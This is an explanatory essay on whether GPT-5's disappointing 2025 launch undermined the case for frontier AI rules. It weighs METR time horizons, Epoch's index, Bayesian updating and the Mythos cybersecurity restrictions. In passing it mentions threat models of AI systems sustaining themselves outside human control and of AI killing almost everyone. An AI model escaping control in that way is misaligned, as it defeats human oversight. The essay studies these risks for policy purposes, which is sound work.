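# Measured trends and conditional rules as replies to AI policy arguments from a single model release

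## The argument that a disappointing model makes AI rules unnecessary

Rules for advanced AI rest largely on legislators' forecast that the most capable models, or their successors, could one day cause serious harm. When a much-awaited model turns out weaker than its maker promised, some people infer that the forecast was wrong and that the rules are no longer needed. This argument became more common in August 2025, after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5.

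The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, applies the word "frontier" to the most sophisticated systems "both current and future", so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, but by August 2025 at least 136 newer models had outscored it on one composite of standard tests, according to *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete.

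The laws then at issue were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which all place duties on developers of such models. SB 53 was still a bill when GPT-5 came out. The weekly newsletter Transformer reported in *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* that the Consumer Technology Association, an industry body, was urging Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose it. Newsom signed the bill, whose full name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026).

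### The launch and the coverage

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the model as a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do whatever people can do, and do it better. He had also promised that talking to it would feel like talking to an expert with a doctorate. On launch day, Krietzberg (2025) wrote in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, a report for the news outlet Puck, that the model was closer to an incremental update than a breakthrough. Users soon posted its mistakes, including a mislabelled map of the United States and a claim that "blueberry" has three b's.

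Some of the trouble came from the product more than the model. ChatGPT now chose automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers, and the switch failed for part of a day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* quotes a post in which Altman wrote that, as a result, GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models without warning, and within a week it had to bring one back.

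The press drew a larger conclusion. *New Scientist* took the modest gains as a sign that progress was slowing, and *The New Yorker* asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" In the *Financial Times*, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI hitting a wall?*, gave a reason why AI might not improve much further. For five years companies had improved their models by using more data and more training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication, and developers have trained some models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2025, the article reported, the companies had used up the free text on the internet and were pressing the limits of chip and energy supplies. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his *New Yorker*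 article, added that bigger training runs had begun to yield less, and that companies had turned to refining finished models for particular kinds of task.

OpenAI disputed this. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that the scaling laws, which link more compute to better models, still held. Altman told reporters at a dinner that chatbots were not going to get much better, but that the underlying models were still improving fast. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the field, told the *Financial Times* that GPT-5 had been the symbol of the effort to reach AGI by scaling, "and it didn't work".

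### What David Sacks wrote

On 9 August, two days after the launch, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, published a post of about 600 words on X. The full text, which the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, does not fit the argument from disappointment well, although commentators have often cited the post as the official version of that argument.

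Sacks began by saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." He meant the narrative of rapid take-off, in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves every rival behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. He made three observations against it. The leading models had similar scores on the standard tests. Companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought impossible under rapid take-off. The models were also growing more specialised, some stronger at coding and others at mathematics or in personality.

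Sacks called the resulting situation "Goldilocks". Five American companies were competing at the frontier, and none had a monopoly. Open-source models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. People still had to set the goals, supply the context and check the output, so he considered predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". He most feared an alliance of corporate and state power that would use AI for censorship and control, and he valued competition because it makes such an alliance harder. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* presented the post's main point as being that strong rival models spread power around. Lichtenberg (2025) likewise put competition first among Sacks's reasons in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*.

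Sacks praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and did not claim that progress had stopped. He also wrote, "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change", a concession that hostile summaries tend to leave out. He did not name GPT-5 or ask anyone to drop a safety rule. Cowen endorsed the post while saying that he was quite pleased with GPT-5, so one could agree with Sacks without being disappointed in the model.

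His evidence does count against the idea that one company will pull far ahead of the rest. It is much weaker evidence against the other dangers that frontier rules address, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, because five companies with similar models could all develop such a model within months of each other.

Sacks also had reasons for resisting safety rules that were unrelated to any model launch. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reports his view that calls for more safety infrastructure amount to giving up the race for AI dominance. By August 2026 he was accusing Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries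 thrive under safety regulation.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument from a disappointing model runs as follows.

1. A much-awaited frontier model disappointed.
2. So AI progress has slowed or stopped.
3. So the dangers that rules for advanced AI address are distant or unreal.
4. Governments should not make rules for distant or unreal dangers.

The argument's conclusion is that governments should not make rules for advanced AI. Its premises are different kinds of claims. The first is about how people received a product, and the second is about how fast models' abilities are changing. The third is a forecast that depends on both that rate and the level of ability models have already reached, because slow progress from a high level may reach a dangerous capability sooner than fast progress from a low one. The fourth is a principle about when to legislate, which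 no test of a model could confirm or refute.

Different people made different parts of the argument. In *AI plateau?*, the Israeli business paper Calcalist argued from the first premise to the third but drew no conclusion about rules. It recalled the March 2023 open letter in which hundreds of experts had asked for a six-month halt to developing more powerful systems, and it concluded that their fears had been misplaced because the new model was "simply not that impressive".

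Sriram Krishnan, Sacks's colleague and a senior White House adviser on AI, made the same argument in one sentence on X, writing that the idea that AGI was imminent had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes the post in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* and observes that GPT-5 was the only reason anyone had yet heard for this claim. Krishnan did not mention regulation in the post, but the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, lists him among the drafters of an executive order directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws. This does not establish that his belief about AGI led to his work on the order. The administration's approach was not consistent either. In a 2026 podcast interview with Krishnan, Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, the host said that the same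 White House had temporarily blocked the release of one Anthropic model and restricted one of OpenAI's.

An article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, comes closest to making the whole argument, though without relying on GPT-5. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve at a compounding rate and may end up killing almost everyone. The article argues that research fields mature along an S-curve, with early bursts of discovery tapering off, and that AI is "gradually slowing down". It concludes that regulating "as if science fiction were science fact" may be the greater risk. It also cites an estimate by Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. The four premises include no such estimate, and adding one makes the fourth easier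 to defend, since a distant danger is a poor reason for a very expensive rule. But the article's main examples of what safety advocates want are licensing regimes and limits on compute, which are among the most burdensome rules proposed.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts a milder version of the last two premises, again without relying on GPT-5. It argues that policymakers should for now spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but that safety measures will become necessary as systems approach general intelligence. This supports postponing some rules until then.

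It is hard to tell how far the full argument moved policy. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate in Washington, said that people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure", a description he rejected. Heikkilä and colleagues wrote that suspicions of a slowdown were starting to feed into American trade and technology policy. They pointed to Sacks's post and to a deal soon afterward that let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. Mowshowitz accepted that the false impression was spreading but doubted that it had caused much. In an earlier essay, *GPT-5*, he noted that the officials concerned had been pursuing the same policies for months and called the launch merely their latest talking point. His chronology is persuasive, but a talking point can still matter to undecided legislators, and in August 2025 such legislators had yet to vote on SB 53.

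Other observers took the same launch as a reason for more regulation. Bloomberg Government's op-ed *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* argued that a company unable to manage a product launch was unfit to handle anything more powerful. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, saw the release as progress in the wrong direction. It called GPT-5 "a dangerous step" towards superintelligence in a statement quoted by Albergotti (2025) in *Why AI can't be trusted for mission-critical work yet*. A model's reception therefore settles very little about policy without other premises.

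A year before the launch, Leicht (2024) predicted this pattern in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*. He wrote that during a plateau, politicians lose interest in regulation and come to distrust the people who warned them, as the villagers did with the boy who cried wolf. He partly blamed the advocates, because those who justify a rule by saying that the next generation of models will be dangerous give their opponents an argument if it is not.

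### Where the three replies meet it

One reply is that the second premise doesn't follow from the first. A launch is a single event, and its reception depends on what people had expected, so measurements over several years are a better way to tell whether progress has slowed. Defenders of this reply most often cite a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person, such as a programmer, two hours. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, produces the estimates. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that GPT-5 fell on METR's existing upward trend, and expressed concern that the launch would give "people like Sacks" a false sense of security. Anyone who asks governments to follow the trend also has to accept the result if the trend changes.

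Two further replies accept the slowdown for the sake of argument. One of them, the appeal to conditional rules, disputes the step from the third premise to the fourth. Legislators can write a rule with a trigger, a stated condition that brings a duty into force. The condition may be a capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, or an amount of training compute used as a proxy for capability. If no model ever meets the condition, no developer has to meet the duty. On this view, legislators have good reason to demand nothing today if a danger is distant, but its distance is a weak reason not to specify what they would demand later. How well such a rule works depends largely on whether its trigger tracks the danger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI laws, warns that laws built on the link between larger training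 runs and greater capability could become less effective if companies find other ways to improve their models.

People who appeal to low cost reject the fourth premise as a general principle. People insure against fires they do not expect. A transparency rule may require a developer to publish its safety policies and test results, report incidents or protect whistleblowers, but the developer can still release a model without asking permission. If such duties cost little, even a small chance of a grave harm may justify them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) defend a strategy of this kind, with measures they believe would reduce risk "without meaningfully impacting innovation". Opponents can answer with figures like Rinehart's, and the dispute is then about how much these particular duties cost.

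Neither reply depends on fast progress, so people who expect a long wait can use both. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was among the first to warn about uncontrollable AI, compared the mood of August 2025 to the start of the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when investment in the field collapsed. He still favoured regulation, and said in an interview excerpted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case for it "isn't about imminence". In the same set of interviews, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI would require a great deal of work now even if it were 30 years off. Many researchers in the camp known as AI ethics think the speed of progress has been exaggerated all along, but they still want rules to address harms that existing systems already cause.

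Neither reply justifies every rule that safety advocates have proposed. A licensing regime that applied to all large models from the first day, whatever their capabilities, would take effect without a trigger, and its burden would be too large to excuse that. Its supporters would need the measured trend to show that the danger is near.

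## What one model release can and cannot show

The second premise of the argument is that AI progress has slowed or stopped. Most people who asserted this in August 2025 had one new piece of evidence, their disappointment with GPT-5. That evidence is weaker the more often launches disappoint people when progress has not slowed, and several things about this launch could have disappointed them regardless of how fast AI was progressing.

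### Why people were disappointed

Many people did not know which model they were judging. Besides the fast model and the reasoning model, OpenAI had released a Pro version under the same name. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people had tested whichever model ChatGPT's automatic switch gave them, when they should have compared the reasoning version with the best of its rivals. Obsolete pointed out that ChatGPT did not make clear which model had produced an answer. Business customers may have had a better experience. Altman soon told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled since the launch, but a company's account of its own sales is weak evidence.

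The name raised expectations too. People expected the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to feel like the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released much of the improvement in GPT-4o, o1 and o3. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and it beat earlier models by double-digit percentages on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. Obsolete suggested that OpenAI could have called that model GPT-5. If it had, people would probably have heard of a triumph in December and a modest upgrade the following August, even though the same technology would have arrived on the same dates.

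Reviewers also compared GPT-5 with very recent rivals. The day after the launch, Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported that it performed about as well as o3 on several coding tests, barely beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on another and did much worse than xAI's Grok 4 on a set of puzzles that people find easy. Claude Opus 4.1 was then three days old, and Grok 4 was a month old. GPT-4 had no such rivals in 2023. GPT-5 showed a much larger gain over OpenAI's older models. It solved 65 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real faults in open-source software, while GPT-4 Turbo had solved 2.8 per cent in late 2023.

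Competition alone can make progress look slow. Suppose the best available model doubles in ability, on some measure, every seven months, and a different company takes the lead each month. Seven successive gains of 10 per cent amount to roughly a doubling, so each new leader will be only about 10 per cent better than the last, and its launch will seem incremental to someone who tried the previous month's leader.

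Some of the tests had too little room left to show another large gain. *New Scientist* had reported that on many benchmarks, or standard tests, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and its reporter gave Obsolete two examples. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86 and GPT-5 added a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, the three models scored 0, 67 and 93.4 per cent. After GPT-4, later models could gain at most 14 more points on MMLU. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Although GPT-5's gain on HumanEval was smaller than GPT-4's, the share of problems failed fell from 33 per cent to 6.6 per cent, a fivefold reduction.

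Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tried to avoid saturation by using different tests for each generation. It chose tests that were prominent at the time and on which the older model scored poorly, and it found dramatic gains both times. This is suggestive, but a low starting score always leaves room for a large gain, and Epoch AI itself called the method naive and the comparison subjective.

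Finally, GPT-5 was not the test of scaling that many people took it for, so it could not show, as Gary Marcus thought it had, that scaling had failed. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, has traditionally used most of the training compute. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said in Transformer that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the model before, and that GPT-5 had not. Another increase of that size would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

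Users' impressions are still useful. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford collected the views of people who had judged models well in their own fields. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no improvement in mathematics, and the election forecaster Jesse Richardson found the model poor at forecasting. Such people can detect weaknesses that a benchmark misses, and their verdict that GPT-5 was an incremental step beyond o3 was fair. But o3 was less than four months old, so they were judging progress over a short period.

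Impressions can also be wrong in the other direction. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. With the tools of early 2025 they took 19 per cent longer, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The trial is a warning against inferring a model's usefulness from either its benchmark scores or how it feels to use.

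### Measuring the two leaps

METR has timed people doing software tasks, and it calculates a model's time horizon from the model's success rate on the same tasks. These time horizons can be used to compare all three generations.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Multiple of the model above | Months after the model above | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – | – | – |
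| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 33 | 34 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 | 29 | 6.1 |

The last column is the number of months divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the multiple. GPT-4's five minutes is about 33 times nine seconds, or 5.06 doublings, and 34 months divided by 5.06 is 6.7 months. GPT-5's 137 minutes is about 27 times GPT-4's five, or 4.78 doublings, and 29 months divided by 4.78 is 6.1 months.

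Obsolete wrote that the two multiples suggested a relative slowdown, although it noted that the second leap had taken five months less. Accounting for the shorter interval removes the slowdown. Epoch AI gives slightly different multiples, 36 and 25, presumably from less rounded figures. Those imply doublings every 6.6 and 6.2 months, so the second leap still has the shorter doubling time.

The calculation supports only the claim that GPT-5 arrived about when the earlier pace implied, not that progress had sped up. If GPT-4's true time horizon was six minutes rather than five, both leaps work out to a doubling every 6.4 months, so a one-minute error in one estimate is enough to remove the difference.

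A trend line through many models is better evidence than a comparison of three. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted one to frontier models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They were more confident in this slope than in the time horizon of any single model. If their tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's time horizon is too high by a similar factor, so the slope barely changes. Doubling every 207 days from GPT-4's five minutes would give a time horizon of about an hour and a half for a model released on GPT-5's launch date. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend".

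A sceptic can still find a slowdown in the same data by starting from o3, but the evidence for it is weak. Kwa and colleagues put o3's time horizon at around 110 minutes. If both estimates were exact, GPT-5's 137 minutes would be a gain of a quarter in under four months, and time horizons would be doubling only about once a year. But o3 was well above the long-run trend line, so a smaller gain after it could bring the next model closer to the line without any change in slope. The estimates are also far from exact. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, METR gave a best estimate of two hours and 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval of 75 minutes to nearly six hours. METR judged that model an on-trend improvement over GPT-5 as well, in a report that OpenAI had the right to review and approve before publication.

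### How far a disappointing launch should change a forecast

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine the launch with the measurement. Under the theorem, evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim according to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance, before the launch, that progress has slowed. A disappointing launch seems to them 70 per cent likely if progress has slowed and 35 per cent likely if it has not, since hype, product faults and strong rivals can spoil a launch in either case. After the launch, the probability that progress has slowed is

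(0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.35) = 0.14 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 33 per cent.

The launch is evidence of a slowdown, and a defender of rules who gave it no weight would also be wrong. But even with that evidence, a slowdown is less likely than not.

METR then reports that the model's time horizon is on trend. The same person thinks such a result 20 per cent likely if progress has slowed and 80 per cent likely if it has not. Starting now from one-third,

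(0.333 × 0.20) ÷ (0.333 × 0.20 + 0.667 × 0.80) ≈ 11 per cent.

They end up less worried about a slowdown than before the launch. The measurement is four times as likely without a slowdown as with one, which outweighs the reception, which is only twice as likely with a slowdown as without.

The second step assumes that, once one knows whether progress has slowed, a disappointing launch makes an on-trend measurement neither more nor less likely. That may be false. A company whose general progress had stalled might concentrate on programming, where it could still improve. Its model would then disappoint most users and do well on METR's software tasks for the same reason. Someone who suspects this might put the chance of an on-trend result at 50 per cent even if progress has slowed, and would then put the chance of a slowdown at about 24 per cent instead of 11.

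The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. A person who thought a slowdown 60 per cent likely before the launch would rise to 75 per cent after it and fall to 43 per cent after the measurement. Two reasonable people can therefore see the same evidence and still disagree, but the evidence can't support certainty. To go from 20 per cent to 95 per cent on the launch alone, someone would have to believe that a disappointing launch was 76 times as likely under a slowdown as without one. Sriram Krishnan expressed something like that confidence when he wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

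### When a weak release would be strong evidence

A model release would be much stronger evidence of a slowdown if other explanations for a small gain had been ruled out. For that, the developer would need to have used far more training compute than before, independent testers would need to have found little gain on tests with plenty of room for improvement, and other developers would need to have had the same experience. Suppose such a result is 50 per cent likely if progress has slowed and 5 per cent likely if it has not. One such result would raise the probability of a slowdown from 20 per cent to 71 per cent, and a second, independent one would raise it to 96 per cent.

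GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is closer to this description than GPT-5 is. OpenAI pretrained it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably an attempt at GPT-5. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's changes to pretraining helped small models but worked less well in large ones, and that the company was running short of good web text. The model was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o and made little impression. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

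The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, defends pretraining by estimating how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. The estimate uses the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Extrapolating from it, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 had gained at least as much over GPT-4 as ten times the compute should bring. GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Epoch AI's composite index of many benchmarks, against 126 for the original GPT-4. But the two-year gap between those models weakens this evidence. Developers learn to use compute better over time, so a 2025 model should beat a forecast based on compute alone.

 

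GPT-4.5 also scored below OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was two months older and scored 142. Similarly, Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly outperform its competitors' best models. These two cases are fair evidence that extra pretraining was no longer the best use of a company's money, but poor evidence that overall progress had slowed, because o1 and its successors were improving quickly through a different method in the same months.

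That route also explains why GPT-5 was not larger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a company that would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million of pretraining and the same spending on post-training. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could manage with competitors so close.

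A sceptic may answer that companies always have a reason for not building the model that would have failed. Epoch AI's account doesn't fully rule this out. Epoch AI concedes that shortages of data and training tasks could prove harder to overcome than it expects, and that developers could not keep expanding post-training at the 2025 pace for much more than a year. Those are good reasons to keep measuring, but they concern what might happen after GPT-5, and GPT-5's reception does very little to strengthen them.

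### Level and rate

The dispute over GPT-5 was mostly about the rate of progress, but many policy decisions depend more on how capable models already are. A single release provides different evidence about each.

A single model release can show that a capability exists. If a model finds a serious flaw in a widely used operating system and engineers confirm it, then models can find such flaws, even if later ones fail to. A release that performs poorly is much weaker evidence of what models can't do, because another company may already have a stronger model, and the same model may do better with a different setup. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with several scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it work through a task in steps. The time horizon was two hours and 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold, but METR's preliminary estimate with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold was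 under an hour. A tester who had used only the Codex scaffold would have underestimated the model by a factor of nearly three.

A strong model is weak evidence of how fast its developer is improving, however. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called r1, and many people concluded that China had caught up. Technology shares lost about a trillion dollars in value. Mowshowitz considers r1 a good but ordinary model, well behind the frontier, which benefited from a misleadingly low cost figure, an attractive app and lucky timing. He called GPT-5's launch a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment". Anyone could try r1 and see what a Chinese company was able to build, but its release did not establish that DeepSeek was improving faster than its American rivals.

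A field with slower progress can reach a dangerous capability first if its models start at a higher level. Suppose the capability requires a time horizon of 32 hours. Models in one field have a time horizon of 16 hours, which doubles every year, so they are one year away. Models in a second field have a time horizon of one hour, which doubles every four months, so they need five doublings and are 20 months away. An official who heard only that progress in the first field was three times slower would prepare for the second field first, even though the first is closer to the dangerous capability.

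METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used both the model's measured level and an aggressive estimate of the rate of improvement to project a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR judged that this would still be too low for the two catastrophic dangers it was assessing: AI systems that speed up AI research more than tenfold and AI systems that can sustain themselves outside human control. It added that it could not rule out a break in the trend.

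### Mythos and the return of pre-release review

In April 2026 a single strong model changed American policy. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose abilities it believed "could reshape cybersecurity". It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

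The Trump administration had until then scorned such concerns. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order that AI companies test models for safety and share the results with the government before release. The next month Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that after Mythos, officials began discussing an executive order that might create a formal government review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration had renamed from the AI Safety Institute, would conduct the reviews.

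One can read this as the error of August 2025 in reverse. Officials had dismissed a danger when one model disappointed people and took it seriously when another alarmed them, without pointing to a trend either time. If one impressive release could reverse the policy within weeks, a dull one might reverse it again. Anthropic also had an interest in making its product sound formidable. The government's response was confused, too: the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 organisations, while some officials were trying to get the model into more government agencies and others were trying to remove Anthropic's models from government altogether after a quarrel over a Pentagon contract.

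On the other reading, the officials were responding to a level of capability, which one model is enough to show. The relevant claim, which people outside Anthropic could check, was that a model existed that could find serious flaws in important software on a large scale. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. The National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, the independent developer Willison accepted the case for restricting access and expected similar capabilities to appear elsewhere before long.

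The second reading better fits the restrictions on Mythos itself. Their justification doesn't depend on a forecast about AGI, and it would have held even if the next model had been disappointing, because the flaws would still have existed and Mythos could still have found them. The inference people drew from GPT-5 was importantly different, because they concluded from one model's weakness that there was no danger, which a weak model cannot establish.

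To justify a general review of new models, one must also infer from Mythos what other companies' models might soon do. That inference is reasonable, given how closely the leading developers had followed one another, but it depends on a rate of progress that Mythos alone does not show. The evidence from Mythos is also about cybersecurity, so it supports testing models for cybersecurity, which is narrower than the review under discussion. Critics quoted no such limit in the administration's plans, and some feared that it would use a power to withhold approval against models whose answers it considered "woke". Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thought some of that worry was warranted.

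Mythos is also an awkward case for people who want policy to follow measured trends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of the model on 8 May, with a notice that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If the model's time horizon was near that limit, it already exceeded the worst case that METR had projected for OpenAI's models by April, although METR had since changed its set of tasks and the two figures are not strictly comparable. A time horizon also averages over many kinds of software work, so it does not indicate when a model will become able to break into an operating system. An official who had followed the trend closely would have expected much stronger models by the spring of 2026, but would still have needed someone to test them to learn that one was dangerous in this way.

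## Measuring the pace of AI progress for policy

An official who promises to follow the trend has to choose a measure of it. Many people choose METR's time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have reposted METR's chart, and quotes the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The main alternative is Epoch AI's composite index. Both measures involve a good deal of judgement, and their weaknesses limit how a law could use them.

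### How METR builds a time horizon

METR begins with a suite of computer-graded tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. By March 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks, with lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, according to METR's (2026) review of the method.

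A model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. It tends to pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because when t equals h, t ÷ h is 1 and p is one-half. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks count for less.

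Suppose that β is 0.86 and h is GPT-5's 137 minutes. The curve then gives the model a 67 per cent chance of passing a one-hour task and a 25 per cent chance of passing an eight-hour one. Its 80 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is only 27 minutes. This is about a fifth of its 50 per cent time horizon, a ratio that Kwa and colleagues found to be typical.

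METR then plots the logarithm of each frontier model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. To estimate the uncertainty in each time horizon, METR draws random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, recalculates the time horizon for each sample, and reports the range that contains 95 per cent of the results.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much sooner than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who are slower than someone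 already familiar with the project.

### How a composite index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks into one scale, so that it can follow models after any single benchmark has become saturated. Its basic equation resembles METR's, but the difficulty of each test comes from the models' scores and not from timing people:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Nobody observes these quantities directly, so a computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together.

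Models that have taken several tests make it possible to compare the difficulty of those tests. Suppose that α is 1 for two tests, and that model X scores 50 per cent on the easy one and 12 per cent on the hard one. The hard test must then be two points more difficult. If a newer model, Y, scores 50 per cent on the hard test, its capability is two points above X's. Its expected score on the easy test is about 88 per cent, even if it never takes that test.

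Epoch AI calls its index an early attempt at "stitching AI benchmarks together", and notes that its method of detecting acceleration assumes one sudden change of pace, though the real change may be gradual. In November 2026 it moved the index to a Bayesian model that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper objection that no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, each of which is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer. A five-point gain may be a small improvement at one place on the scale and a very large one at another. Lewis concludes that people can't properly show that AI is either "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". The objection is sound, but it matters less for policy than for forecasting, because a regulator often needs to know only whether a model is better at something than any earlier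 model.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was five minutes, so part of the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was easier than the ratio of their time horizons suggests. This does not explain the growth since GPT-5, because frontier models were by then well past 30 minutes.

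### The trend since August 2025

Two weeks after GPT-5's launch, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the long run. He had seen fairly good arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by that date, but GPT-5 fell far short. Progress was faster than the historical trend but slower than some people in the field had thought possible.

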